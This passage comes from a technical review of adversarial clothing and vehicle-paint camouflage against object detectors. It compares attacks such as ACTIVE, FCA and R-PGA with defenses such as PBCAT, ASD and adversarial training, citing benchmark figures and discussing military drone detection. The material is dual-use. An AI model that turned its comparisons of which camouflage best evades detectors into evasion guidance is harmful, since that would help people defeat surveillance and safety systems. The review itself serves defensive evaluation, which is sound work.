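| Faster R-CNN, AdvCaT | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, AdvTexture | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
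| FCOS, AdvCaT | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, AdvTexture | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| DN-DETR, AdvCaT | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT prevented about 60% of the loss, close to the 70% it prevented under AdvPatch. This is the best result for any form of patch training against a pattern that covers most of the body. The protection was uneven across detectors, as AdvCaT still reduced the PBCAT version of FCOS to 26.0, and AdvTexture reduced that of DN-DETR to 16.8. These two detectors were trained on smaller, fainter patches, which may explain part of the difference.

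The ten patch defenses without adversarial training were almost useless against both attacks, with none scoring an AP above 6.0. Jedi had the highest AP of the ten against patches, 64.4, but fell to 2.3 and 0.7 against these attacks. The tested version of Ad-YOLO fell from 39.0 under AdvPatch to 0.5 and 0.2. It had learned to draw boxes around patches, which a full outfit doesn't contain.

With l-infinity training, robustness to patches was only loosely connected to robustness to adversarial clothing. On FCOS, the training lowered AP under AdvPatch by 24 points but raised it under AdvTexture by 30. On DN-DETR, it raised AP under AdvPatch by 21 points but did not raise it against the clothes. A defender who chose between these detectors by their patch scores could easily pick the one that does worse against clothing.

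Some of the protection against clothes may come from the pretrained backbone. Li and colleagues ran MTD, an older form of l-infinity training, without an adversarially trained backbone. It scored 34.5 under AdvCaT but only 1.4 under AdvTexture. The newer form, with such a backbone, scored 39.6 and 30.5. PBCAT uses the same kind of backbone, so its lead over an undefended detector isn't entirely due to the patches and noise used in detector training. Its lead over the newer l-infinity version is a fairer measure of what the patches add.

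### What the patches contribute

Li and colleagues trained further versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of PBCAT left out or changed:

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise alone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
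| Half chosen by gradient, and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against clothes. It didn't protect against patches either, since the trained detector did slightly worse under AdvPatch than the undefended one. The result therefore doesn't show whether robustness to patches transfers to clothes. To test transfer, researchers would need to take a detector that resists patches after training on patches alone, like some of those that Hingun and colleagues trained on road signs, and attack it with a pattern over the whole object.

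Comparing training on noise alone with training on noise and square patches is more informative. With the patches added, robustness to AdvPatch improved, but AP fell from 30.5 to 24.9 under AdvTexture and from 39.6 to 19.5 under AdvCaT. We would expect this if the detector had learned defenses that only work against patches. However, Li and colleagues used an existing detector for the noise-only result, so other differences in training may account for some of the gap.

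Choosing sub-patches by gradient reversed the effect, raising AP by more than 35 points against both kinds of clothing. This step removes half of the patch, so the detector trained on a smaller adversarial area, yet it became much better at resisting a larger one. Perhaps scattered squares resemble a patterned fabric more than a solid block does, or perhaps they leave enough of the person visible for the detector to learn from. The position of the squares matters, since choosing them at random was much less effective against AdvTexture.

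Larger patches did not help. In the version with 16 sub-patches, AP under AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 49.1 when the square was widened to 1.5 times its normal size, and to 24.6 at twice its normal size. Under AdvCaT, AP fell from 46.2 to 38.5 and 43.6 at the same two sizes. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of half reduced AP to 19.0 under AdvTexture and 43.7 under AdvCaT.

When Li and colleagues selected individual pixels instead of small squares, AP rose slightly to 59.4 against the AdvCaT outfit but fell to 20.4 against the AdvTexture outfit. Of the nine versions that combined patches and noise, the one with the highest AdvPatch score, 80.4, ranked eighth under AdvCaT.

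The paper gives two figures for PBCAT under AdvTexture, 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in the tests that remove or replace parts of the method. The published conference version by Li and colleagues has the same discrepancy. The lower figure is safer to use because it matches the 29.7-point improvement they claim over earlier defenses. The difference is too small to affect the comparisons above.

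### Stronger textures and independent tests

PBCAT has apparently never been tested against Texture3D. This gap is serious because Texture3D restricts the attacker less than AdvTexture, which needs a repeating pattern, or AdvCaT, which needs camouflage shapes and colors. Results for l-infinity training give some idea of how much these restrictions matter. Both groups of researchers took their Faster R-CNN with l-infinity training from the same earlier work on robust detectors, and it scored 30.5 under AdvTexture and 39.6 under AdvCaT, but 5.97 under Texture3D. PBCAT could do better than l-infinity training under Texture3D, since it trains on much stronger changes than faint noise, but its score of 60.2 probably overstates how well it would do against an attacker who can choose any pattern.

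AdvTexture and AdvCaT are no longer the strongest clothing attacks. *AdvReal* (2025) reports that AdvTexture succeeded in 19.7% of physical tests on the detector YOLOv12, compared with 70.1% for the paper's own pattern. In Wang and colleagues' tests on an undefended YOLOv5, AdvCaT had an attack success rate of 73.6%, compared with 97.5% for AdvTiles. These figures don't measure how well the newer patterns would work against a hardened detector, which a defender should want to know.

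All the main results come from one laboratory. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the papers on AdvTexture, AdvCaT, the l-infinity training, Texture3D and PBCAT. The tests use similar images and software, which makes them easier to compare. But no outside group seems to have repeated either the test of the nine defenses or PBCAT's clothing results. Wang and colleagues cite the nine-defense test but attack only undefended detectors. The code for both the nine-defense test and PBCAT is public, so a replication could reuse it.

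The physical evidence for PBCAT is also thin. Li and colleagues tested it on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, and report that it detected them in most frames. The clothes predate PBCAT, so this was a transfer attack. Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test of Faster R-CNN, using 192 frames for each type of clothing, all made for the undefended detector. With l-infinity training alone, AP was already 99 for AdvTexture and 100 for AdvCaT, so good results in such a test prove little.

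### Blurring strong contrasts

In 2026, the same laboratory proposed a defense that works without any training on patches. Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, looks for the strong contrasts that patches and clothing textures share:

1. The software converts the image to grayscale and measures its contrasts at three scales with a wavelet transform.
2. It marks every area where the contrast exceeds a fixed threshold at any of the scales, and blurs those areas in the original image.
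3. It repeats this with one, two and three scales, to allow for different distances.
4. A detector with l-infinity training processes the three blurred images and the original, and the software merges the resulting boxes.

The researchers tried three adaptive attacks. One optimized the pattern through the whole defense, another added a penalty on strong contrasts, and a third kept the pattern's brightness within a range too narrow to exceed the threshold. They report the lowest AP of the three. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN and, for comparison, PBCAT's scores from a separate test by Li and colleagues.

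| Defense | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ASD alone | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| l-infinity training alone | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| ASD and l-infinity training | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| PBCAT | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Zhang, Chang and colleagues did not test PBCAT, but their scores for the undefended detector and for l-infinity training are within two points of Li and colleagues', so the two sets of results can reasonably be compared. ASD with l-infinity training scored about ten points higher than PBCAT under AdvTexture and slightly lower under AdvCaT. On FCOS it scored 66.6 under AdvTexture and 31.8 under AdvCaT, both somewhat better than PBCAT. So patch training is not the only way to get this much protection against adversarial clothing. ASD also needs no retraining, although it takes about two and a half times as long to process an image.

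The researchers argue that the two parts cover for each other, because a pattern weak enough to escape the blurring is also weak enough for l-infinity training to handle. They support this with a proof. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the contrast that the change adds at scale $i$ is at most

$$|D_i|\le 2^i\epsilon$$

But this shows only that faint changes have low contrast. The argument depends on the converse, which is false because a low-contrast change can be large. Repainting a white car door plain black, for example, changes every pixel on it by a large amount but adds contrast only at the edges. ASD would leave most of the door alone, and l-infinity training prepares the detector only for changes of a few brightness levels.

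In practice, ASD did well against the low-contrast patterns the researchers tried, so this gap in the argument may be hard to exploit on clothes. It could matter more on vehicles, which have larger plain surfaces and where attackers often smooth the paint anyway. The researchers tested only AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and state that no unconstrained texture attack exists. But Texture3D needs neither tiles nor camouflage colors, and would have been a harder test.

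### From clothes to vehicles

Clothing patterns deform with every change of pose, so *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) optimizes shirts, trousers and hats over an entire walking sequence. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, textures optimized for one exact position lost some of their effect when they shifted on the body. Car panels are rigid, so an attacker has fewer variations to cover and can plan the pattern more precisely. In this respect, clothing tests may underestimate how badly a patch defense would do against a painted car.

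A car also has larger and flatter surfaces than a person. The nine defenses did best when people stood sideways and showed less of the pattern, but a car shows more of its paint from the side than from the front. From a drone, the roof and bonnet may be the largest visible areas. Most clothing tests keep the camera near eye level. Wang and colleagues raised theirs to 30 degrees, which reduced the attack success rate of AdvTiles from 98.8% to 88.9% and that of AdvCaT from 47.0% to 15.1%. A vehicle attacker has to cover a wider range of camera angles. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), which attacks heat cameras, aims to work from every horizontal direction and every elevation from level with the car to directly above it.

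The target's class may also matter. A detector can mistake a car for a truck or a bus, but few labels are similar to "person". Clothing attacks are mainly designed to lower the "person" score, so these tests provide little evidence about mislabeling. PBCAT's training images include vehicles, but Li and colleagues tested textures only on people. Researchers could attack the same detectors with vehicle paint without retraining them.

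Distance is the hardest difference to judge. The main physical tests took place at 4 meters, and Wang and colleagues' digital tests covered 3 to 9 meters. Over that range, the attack success rate of AdvTiles fell from 95.9% to 60.8%. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector missed more people at longer distances whatever they wore. Reconnaissance drones usually film vehicles from much farther away. A vehicle's larger size makes up for some of the distance, and fine details in the paint blur, which weakens the pattern. But l-infinity training made Faster R-CNN worse at finding small objects, so a hardened detector could miss more vehicles at long range even without camouflage, offsetting the benefit of the weaker pattern.

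## Tests of camouflaged vehicles in simulators and outdoors

Researchers do not appear to have trained a vehicle detector on adversarial patches and then attacked it with whole-vehicle paint, whether the paint was designed to fool that detector or a different one.

Researchers who design vehicle camouflage test it on standard detectors. Suryanto and colleagues attacked 12 publicly available ones, Lou and colleagues eight, and Lian and colleagues 48, none of them hardened against attacks. *RAUCA* (2024), the first paper on the attack of that name, recommends adversarial training with its own camouflage, which is a different defense from training on patches. Researchers who harden detectors against patches have tested them on people, road signs and cars with a patch on the roof.

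The test of REIN-EAD, a defense in which the camera moves to get further views of a vehicle, comes a little closer to whole-vehicle camouflage, but it still uses patches. They cover 25% of the vehicle's bounding box, about as much as PBCAT's full training square covers in a side view of a car. The rest of the box looks normal, and the camera can move to a position from which the patch looks narrow or is out of sight, which is impossible when the whole vehicle is painted. A moving camera might also help against paint, since most camouflage works better from some directions than from others, but a test with patches can't show whether it does.

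Tests on ordinary detectors show how much camouflage reduces detection, which conditions change that effect, and how much of it any unusual paint would cause. They can't show how much adversarial training on patches would help.

### Patches and paint on the same cars

One of Suryanto and colleagues' tests of ACTIVE includes a patch attack. They tested five cars that had not been used to optimize the paint, at 20 places in the CARLA simulator. The camera viewed each car from all sides, from 5 to 15 meters away and up to 45 degrees above, which gave 14,400 images for each pattern. The patches came from UPC, an older attack, and went on the bonnet, doors, roof and back. The test also included two unoptimized patterns as controls, one random and one a simple camouflage. The table shows AP for cars.

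| Detector | Ordinary paint | UPC patches | Random pattern | Simple camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 22.6 |
| YOLOv7 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 69.6 | 41.6 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.2 | 80.6 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 30.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.6 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8 | 73.6 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 14.7 |
| PVT | 88.6 | 86.6 | 78.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 |

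The patches lowered the detectors' AP by 2 to 10 points, and the ACTIVE paint lowered it by 37 to 69. So a detector can do well against patches on several panels and still lose most of its AP under paint. The comparison somewhat understates the damage patches can do, because UPC was designed to attack Faster R-CNN and transfers badly to other detectors, while the ACTIVE paint transferred well from YOLOv3 to the other five.

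Comparing ACTIVE with the controls shows how much of the loss comes from optimizing the pattern. The random pattern alone lowered Deformable DETR's score by 36 points, more than half of the drop ACTIVE caused. It lowered YOLOv7's score by only 7 points, compared with 23 for the simple camouflage and 51 for ACTIVE. In a future test of patch training, a detector that had merely got used to strange surfaces would therefore recover some of these points without resisting the optimized pattern.

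Suryanto and colleagues also tested the paint on segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One such network correctly labeled 91% of the pixels on normal cars, 78% on cars with the random pattern and 17% on cars with ACTIVE. A defender therefore can't expect to avoid the paint's effect by switching to this type of network.

### FCA in a more realistic simulator

Researchers usually report how well a camouflage works in images from the renderer they used to design it. In Wang and colleagues' original tests of FCA, detectors missed or mislabeled the painted car from several directions. Suryanto and colleagues found that FCA lost effectiveness in Unreal Engine 4 when they compared four attacks by applying each finished texture to the same Audi. The table shows YOLOv3's AP for the car.

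| Paint | Images from the attack's own renderer | Unreal Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 99.6 |
| DAS | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| FCA | 52.1 | 92.3 |
| DTA | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| ACTIVE | 1.3 | 7.3 |

In a larger test with more camera positions, FCA was no better than random paint at reducing detection. The average AP of four detectors was 76.9 with FCA and 73.1 with the random pattern, so any remaining effect could have come from the car's unfamiliar look.

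DTA lost some of its effect too, and ACTIVE lost little. But Suryanto and colleagues had trained ACTIVE's lighting network on images from this engine, which gave their attack an advantage. They also used FCA's published texture instead of optimizing a new one for the engine. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) moves several older attacks into one renderer before comparing them, so that differences between renderers don't determine the result.

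An independent test by Lou and colleagues in CARLA supports part of the finding. FCA had little effect on YOLOv3, lowering AP only from 52.5 to 49.8, but it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 57.1 to 35.1.

Simulators have limits even with more realistic light. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) argues that they offer only a few vehicle models and ready-made scenes, and edits real photographs instead. This adds variety but drops the requirement that a single paint job work from every side.

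### Small losses in the DCI benchmark

Detectors lost much less accuracy in a benchmark called DCI than in the tests of ACTIVE. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, pasted an Audi drawn by a differentiable renderer into backgrounds from CARLA. They gave the renderer the camera position and the direction and strength of the light so that the car would match the scene. The main part of the benchmark has more than 20,000 positions, 40 angles and 15 distances. The table shows by how many points each attack reduced AP in that part.

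| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| FCA | 8.6 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| ASA | 23.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 |

YOLOv6 did best, with an average drop of 6.8 points by these figures, though the abstract gives 6.59. ASA, an attack from 2022, was about twice as effective as the other two attacks, mainly because of its result on YOLOv3.

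The three attacks had similar effects in some scenes, even though nothing limited how strongly they could change the paint. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that further improvements to such attacks might be approaching a limit. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a longer optimization might have produced more effective camouflage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who give the settings for the same attacks in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, optimized each texture in a single pass through the images, one image at a time, with a step size of 0.00001. FCA's designers had gone through their images up to five times.

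The comparison also did not include random paint. Random patterns lowered the scores of Suryanto and colleagues' detectors by 7 to 36 points, so any unfamiliar texture could have caused the drop of 7 or 8 points seen with DAS and FCA. YOLOv6 may therefore have done well more because it tolerates unfamiliar paint than because it resists attacks.

### Newer detectors and newer attacks

Lian and colleagues' benchmark, PADetBench, includes a control with random noise on the car. Its images cover ten kinds of weather, eight directions, five distances and two camera heights. The table shows AP for some of the 48 detectors.

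| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 82.7 | 64.2 | 37.1 |
| RTMDet | 87.5 | 71.7 | 62.5 |
| YOLOv7 | 90.6 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |

On YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, the optimized paint was only 1 to 3 points more effective than random noise. On DETR, noise alone caused most of the drop in detection performance. The optimization accounted for more than half of the drop only on some detectors, such as Deformable DETR.

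The YOLOv7 result also differs from Suryanto and colleagues' own test, in which ACTIVE lowered this detector's AP to 41.6. To investigate such gaps, Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and distant positions, and several attacks became notably more effective against YOLOv7.

Every figure in the table comes from a transfer attack, because ACTIVE optimized its camouflage on YOLOv3. The table therefore doesn't show that recent YOLO detectors resist camouflage. Dimitriu and colleagues optimized TACO on YOLOv8 and lowered that detector's AP for a truck to 1.9. The two tests used different vehicles and different versions of Unreal Engine, so the attacker's knowledge of the detector may not explain the whole gap. Still, a detector whose AP stays at 76 under one attack and falls to 2 under another isn't robust in any useful sense. A patch-trained detector tested only with existing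 camouflage could likewise seem robust and then fail against camouflage optimized on it.

Paint has also become better at fooling detectors it wasn't optimized on. Lou and colleagues (2026) compared attacks from several years in CARLA, using six kinds of weather, distances of 5 to 20 meters and camera angles from level with the car to directly above it. They tested each attack on 4,320 images. The attackers optimized all the paint on YOLOv3, so the average in the table includes five detectors they hadn't used.

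| Paint | Year | AP on YOLOv3 | Average AP on six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 52.5 | 61.3 |
| FCA | 2021 | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| DTA | 2022 | 34.6 | 32.4 |
| ACTIVE | 2023 | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| RAUCA | 2024 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| RAUCA, extended | 2024 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | 2025 | 12.1 | 17.9 |
| R-PGA | 2026 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

Attacks have exceeded their suspected limit. The paint covers the car in much the same way as in 2021, but the average AP for painted cars has fallen from 48 to 7. Without access to the detector, R-PGA lowered AP from 74.0 to 3.3 on YOLOX, which Lian and colleagues counted among the more robust detectors. Lou and colleagues did not test random paint as a control, so some of each drop may again come from unfamiliar paint.

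ACTIVE lowered the car's AP from 52.5 to 19.3 in this test, a drop of 33 points, and from 90.7 to 19.5 in Suryanto and colleagues' main test on YOLOv3, a drop of 71 points. Comparing only the APs under ACTIVE would be misleading, because they are nearly equal even though the ordinary car's AP differed greatly between the tests.

Two large pre-trained models did much better than the six detectors. R-PGA lowered AP only from 89.9 to 74.2 on DINO and from 93.9 to 67.5 on GLIP. However, this paint was also transferred from another model, and Lou and colleagues didn't optimize any against DINO or GLIP. The smaller version of DINO in PADetBench fell much further, from 78.0 to 35.1 with random noise and to 23.6 with ACTIVE.

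### Printed paint on model cars

Physical tests mostly use scale models because wrapping a real car for every attack would be expensive. Suryanto and colleagues printed two 1:10 scale models of the Tesla Model 3, one with a normal finish and one with ACTIVE paint optimized on YOLOv3. They photographed each model 240 times with a phone, in five real places and from all directions.

| Detector | Normal car | ACTIVE |
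|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.8 | 8.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.8 | 26.3 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.3 | 26.3 |
| YOLOX | 96.3 | 40.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.0 | 48.8 |

This is strong evidence that printed paint can work on detectors the attacker hasn't seen. The test had no third car with a random pattern or simple camouflage, so it doesn't show how much the optimization contributed. Suryanto and colleagues also picked the texture that had done best against YOLOv3, so a typical result would probably be weaker.

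Lou and colleagues printed patterns on stickers and put them on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5. For each attack, they took about 1,200 photographs from 20 to 50 centimeters away, equivalent to 5 to 12 meters for a real car. The only detector was YOLOv3, and the only control was the car without stickers. R-PGA lowered AP from 91.3 to 28.4, which is 4.4 points below the next best attack, ACTIVE, at 32.8. The paper instead reports a lead of 6.1 points over the extended RAUCA, which it calls the best competing attack.

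Comparing these photographs with Lou and colleagues' simulator test gives some idea of how much less effective the attacks are in the physical world. The baselines are very different, so the table shows the share of YOLOv3's AP that each attack removed.

| Attack | Simulator | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| DTA | 34% | 9% |
| ACTIVE | 63% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | 77% | 38% |
| RAUCA, extended | 79% | 62% |
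| R-PGA | 96% | 69% |

Most of the attacks were weaker on the physical model than in the simulator, but by very different amounts. The paint by Liang and colleagues reduced AP more than ACTIVE did in the simulator but much less on the model, while ACTIVE did not become weaker. A defender who printed the attack that was strongest in a simulator might therefore end up with a fairly weak physical test. The comparison is rough because the simulator tests covered more camera heights and more varied weather.

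Results also vary between physical tests. ACTIVE removed 90% of YOLOv3's AP on the Tesla and 64% on the Audi. The cars, printing methods, light and camera positions all differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

Tests on scale models could make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be on the road. A sticker on a toy car doesn't have the gloss, dirt or panel gaps of a real one. The background is also out of proportion, and a detector may use the surroundings to recognize a vehicle.

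### Viewpoint

In Suryanto and colleagues' simulator test, camera height affected the attacks more than direction or distance did. This matters for drones, which view vehicles from above, at angles many attackers leave out.

Even an ordinary car can be hard to detect from a high camera. YOLOv3's AP for the unpainted car was only 52.5 on Lou and colleagues' images, which included views from directly overhead, as well as darkness and fog. If a detector already misses many vehicles from above, a defender has to measure that loss separately before attributing missed detections to the paint.

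*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* argues that standard attack methods concentrate the effective parts of the pattern on the car's front and rear, leaving large areas of the sides with little effect. The paper's own method hides parts of the texture at random moments during optimization, so the attack must also exploit weaknesses elsewhere on the car. A detector could withstand paint that works mainly at the front and rear by relying on the sides, which patch training may well encourage, but that detector would fail against paint that works on every panel.

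In some views, adversarial paint helps the detector. One scene in the DCI benchmark shows the car turning left at an intersection, seen from a driver's viewpoint. At noon, YOLOv3's AP was 42.2 with ordinary paint, 58.7 with FCA and 69.6 with DAS. Perhaps the bold patterns made the car stand out from a background that otherwise obscured it. The result of a test from a single fixed position could therefore depend heavily on the position chosen.

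### Distance

Most of these tests cover a narrow range of distances. In the simulator, Suryanto and colleagues tested no farther than 15 meters, and Lou and colleagues no farther than 20. Lian and colleagues found that attacks were more effective after they removed distant positions, but they removed bad weather and night at the same time, so distance may not have been the main cause.

Distances in tests with scale models can be unclear. Suryanto and colleagues report 5 to 12.5 meters but don't say whether this is the real distance to the model or the equivalent for a full-size car. If it is the real distance, the test is equivalent to viewing a full-size car from 50 to 125 meters, which is much more impressive. Lou and colleagues' distances don't have this ambiguity.

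### Light and weather

The photographs of the model Audi show the effect of lighting most clearly, because Lou and colleagues repeated them in strong, normal and low light. The table shows YOLOv3's AP.

| Paint | Strong | Normal | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| DTA | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| RAUCA, extended | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
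| ACTIVE | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| R-PGA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 |

Lighting barely affected detection of the ordinary car, but it considerably changed the effect of the paint. Every attack was weakest in low light. The paint by Liang and colleagues was about as effective as ACTIVE in normal light, but it lowered detection by only 10 points in low light.

Night doesn't always protect a detector. In a DCI scene with a stationary camera, FCA lowered YOLOv3's AP by 8 points at noon, 10 at a wet sunset and 35 on a clear night. On Faster R-CNN, the same paint lowered AP by 18 points at sunset but had almost no effect at night. Zhang and colleagues' figures for individual scenes differ widely with the weather, although they describe the results as similar. The DCI results may disagree with those of Lou and colleagues because the DCI night is simulated, with a pasted-in car, while Lou and colleagues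 photographed a real object.

Attackers can prepare for changing light by varying the weather during optimization, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their extended RAUCA held up better on the model car than the paint by Liang and colleagues. A defense test should therefore include paint optimized for the test's lighting.

### Why a weak attack proves little about a defense

Camouflage can lose more of its effect when it is moved from a model to a real vehicle. In a recent preprint, camouflage on a full-size vehicle was much less effective outdoors than in digital tests. This is reassuring for anyone who runs an ordinary detector, but it makes defenses harder to evaluate.

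Suppose $U_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ is the undefended detector's AP on a vehicle with non-optimized paint, $U_{\mathrm{adv}}$ its AP under adversarial paint and $H_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the hardened detector's AP under adversarial paint. The share of the loss that hardening prevents is then

$$\frac{H_{\mathrm{adv}}-U_{\mathrm{adv}}}{U_{\mathrm{ctrl}}-U_{\mathrm{adv}}}$$

In a hypothetical simulator test, camouflage paint lowers the undefended detector's score from 90 to 20, and the hardened detector scores 62, so hardening prevents 60% of the loss. An error of two points in the hardened score would change this result by only 3 percentage points. Outdoors, the same paint lowers the undefended detector's score only from 90 to 85, and the hardened detector scores 88. Hardening again prevents 60% of the loss, but the same error would change this result by 40 percentage points. With a few hundred photographs,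 such an error is quite possible.

Leaving out the undefended detector would be an even worse mistake. An AP of 88 under adversarial paint shows little benefit from a defense if the same detector scores 85 without it. In low-light photographs of the model Audi, for example, unhardened YOLOv3 scored 81.5 against the paint by Liang and colleagues, compared with 23.5 against the same paint in normal light.

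The hardened detector also needs its own control with ordinary and random paint, because training can change how well it finds vehicles. The attacker then has to optimize the paint again, this time against the hardened detector. In the clothing tests, l-infinity training looked almost perfect against printed clothes made for the undefended detector but failed against clothes made for the hardened one. Nobody has printed vehicle paint optimized against a patch-trained detector, so an outdoor test with existing patterns would cover only the easier case, where the camouflage was made for a different detector.

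The camouflage's weakness outdoors can also be temporary. If the paint fails because the optimization ignored reflections or low light, the attacker can include those conditions and print a new version, so the defender would have gained only time.

### Range in military use

Distances of up to 20 meters are relevant to self-driving cars, but military sensors often have to find vehicles from much farther away. The Dutch research institute TNO has digitally attacked footage of military vehicles at 1,000 to 5,000 meters. Such an attack can show whether a pattern works on images of distant vehicles, but not whether paint on a real vehicle would produce the same pattern in the camera.

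Through the same lens, a vehicle at 1,000 meters fills about 1/2,500 as many pixels as it does at 20 meters. A telephoto lens can restore the pixel count, but haze and moving air still blur the fine details of a pattern. An attacker would therefore need large, simple shapes at long range, and adversarial training on finely detailed patches may not prepare a detector for them.

Paint that fools a visible-light camera may hardly show up in thermal images, because thermal cameras record heat instead of color. All the simulator and model-car results above are for visible light, so they shouldn't be applied to thermal sensors.

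## What training on rendered camouflage achieves

A developer who wants a detector to withstand whole-vehicle paint can train it on images of painted vehicles instead of hoping that patch training carries over. Painting real vehicles is expensive, so most of the images would have to come from a renderer or simulator. Researchers who design camouflage attacks recommend this training but have published very little evidence that it works.

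### Three training procedures

The simplest procedure uses a fixed library of finished camouflage textures. The developer renders them on vehicle models from many angles, labels each vehicle correctly and adds the images to the ordinary training set. The textures may be free, because attack researchers often publish theirs. Zhou and colleagues, for example, ran their comparisons with the official textures of DAS, FCA, DTA and ACTIVE. But the textures stay the same while the detector changes, so this is data augmentation and not adversarial training in the strict sense.

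In periodic regeneration, the developer pauses training at intervals, optimizes new textures against the current detector and adds them to the library. Bayer and colleagues followed this pattern with patches, in five rounds of attack and training.

Full adversarial training optimizes the texture inside every training step. In the notation used earlier for camouflage attacks, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\big[L(\theta,\ R(m,T,c)+B_c,\ y_c)\big]\Big]$$

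Here $m$ is a 3D model of a vehicle, $T$ its texture and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of textures that the developer allows. The conditions $c$ now include the scene as well as the camera and the light, so $B_c$ is the background in that view and $y_c$ the correct box and label. The loss $L$ and the weights $\theta$ mean the same as in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. For each vehicle, the inner maximization searches for the single texture with the highest average loss over all views. The developer also needs the ordinary loss on real photographs, or the detector may get worse at finding normal vehicles.

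In practice, the developer estimates the average from a handful of random views, which can miss a weak spot. If the paint hides a car from only one direction in twenty, eight random views will all miss that direction in 66% of training steps ($0.95^8$). Viewpoint-focused adversarial training searches for the worst views instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ L(\theta,\ R(m,T_0,c)+B_c,\ y_c)\Big]$$

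Training the detector on the angles and lighting in which it does worst, with the car in ordinary paint $T_0$, would be useful for drones, since even a car without camouflage can be hard to detect from overhead. But it wouldn't prepare the detector for camouflage, because the texture never changes. A developer could address both problems by optimizing the texture over random views, then training on the views in which that texture most reduces detection.

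### What the procedures cost

Researchers use tens of thousands of images to design a single camouflage texture. Liang and colleagues went through 20,000 images three times, for a total of 60,000 passes, where a pass means rendering an image, running the detector on it and computing the gradient. Zhou and colleagues needed about 131,000 passes, and *RAUCA*, the first version of their attack, needed about 205,000.

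The numbers in this example are assumed. Ordinary training takes 100,000 steps with eight images each, or 800,000 passes. A finished texture takes 60,000 passes. If the developer optimizes the texture inside each training step, using 10 updates averaged over 8 views, each step needs 10 × 8 = 80 more passes.

| Procedure | Passes for the textures | Total, including training | Compared with ordinary training |
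|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library of 20 textures | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 times |
| Ten rounds with 5 new textures each | 3.0 million | 3.8 million | 4.8 times |
| Ten updates in every step | 8.0 million | 8.8 million | 11 times |
| A finished texture in every step | 6 billion | 6 billion | 7,500 times |

The training in the last row would take too much computation for anyone to run. A well-equipped laboratory could manage ten updates per step, but those amount to only 80 passes, and a finished texture takes 60,000, so the detector would train against a weak attack. The developer can reduce this problem by carrying the texture over from one step to the next, as Hingun and colleagues did with their patches, so that it keeps improving while the detector learns.

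Each additional vehicle adds work, unless the same repeated tile works on all of them. The attacker's lighting network also needs training, for which Zhou and colleagues rendered 73,728 images of one Audi. They found that a network pre-trained on seven simpler and more varied objects needed about a fifth as many rounds of training for a new vehicle (10 instead of 51 for a Nissan Patrol). A defender could pre-train a network in the same way.

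### PhyCamo's training experiment

Only one paper, *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), appears to report retraining detectors on whole-vehicle camouflage. It optimizes a texture with a differentiable renderer on images from 155 places in the CARLA simulator. An image-generating diffusion model fills in extra background so that the car looks farther away, and the software also varies the brightness. Part of the loss pushes the network's internal features for the painted car away from those for the ordinary car and toward those for the same road without a car.

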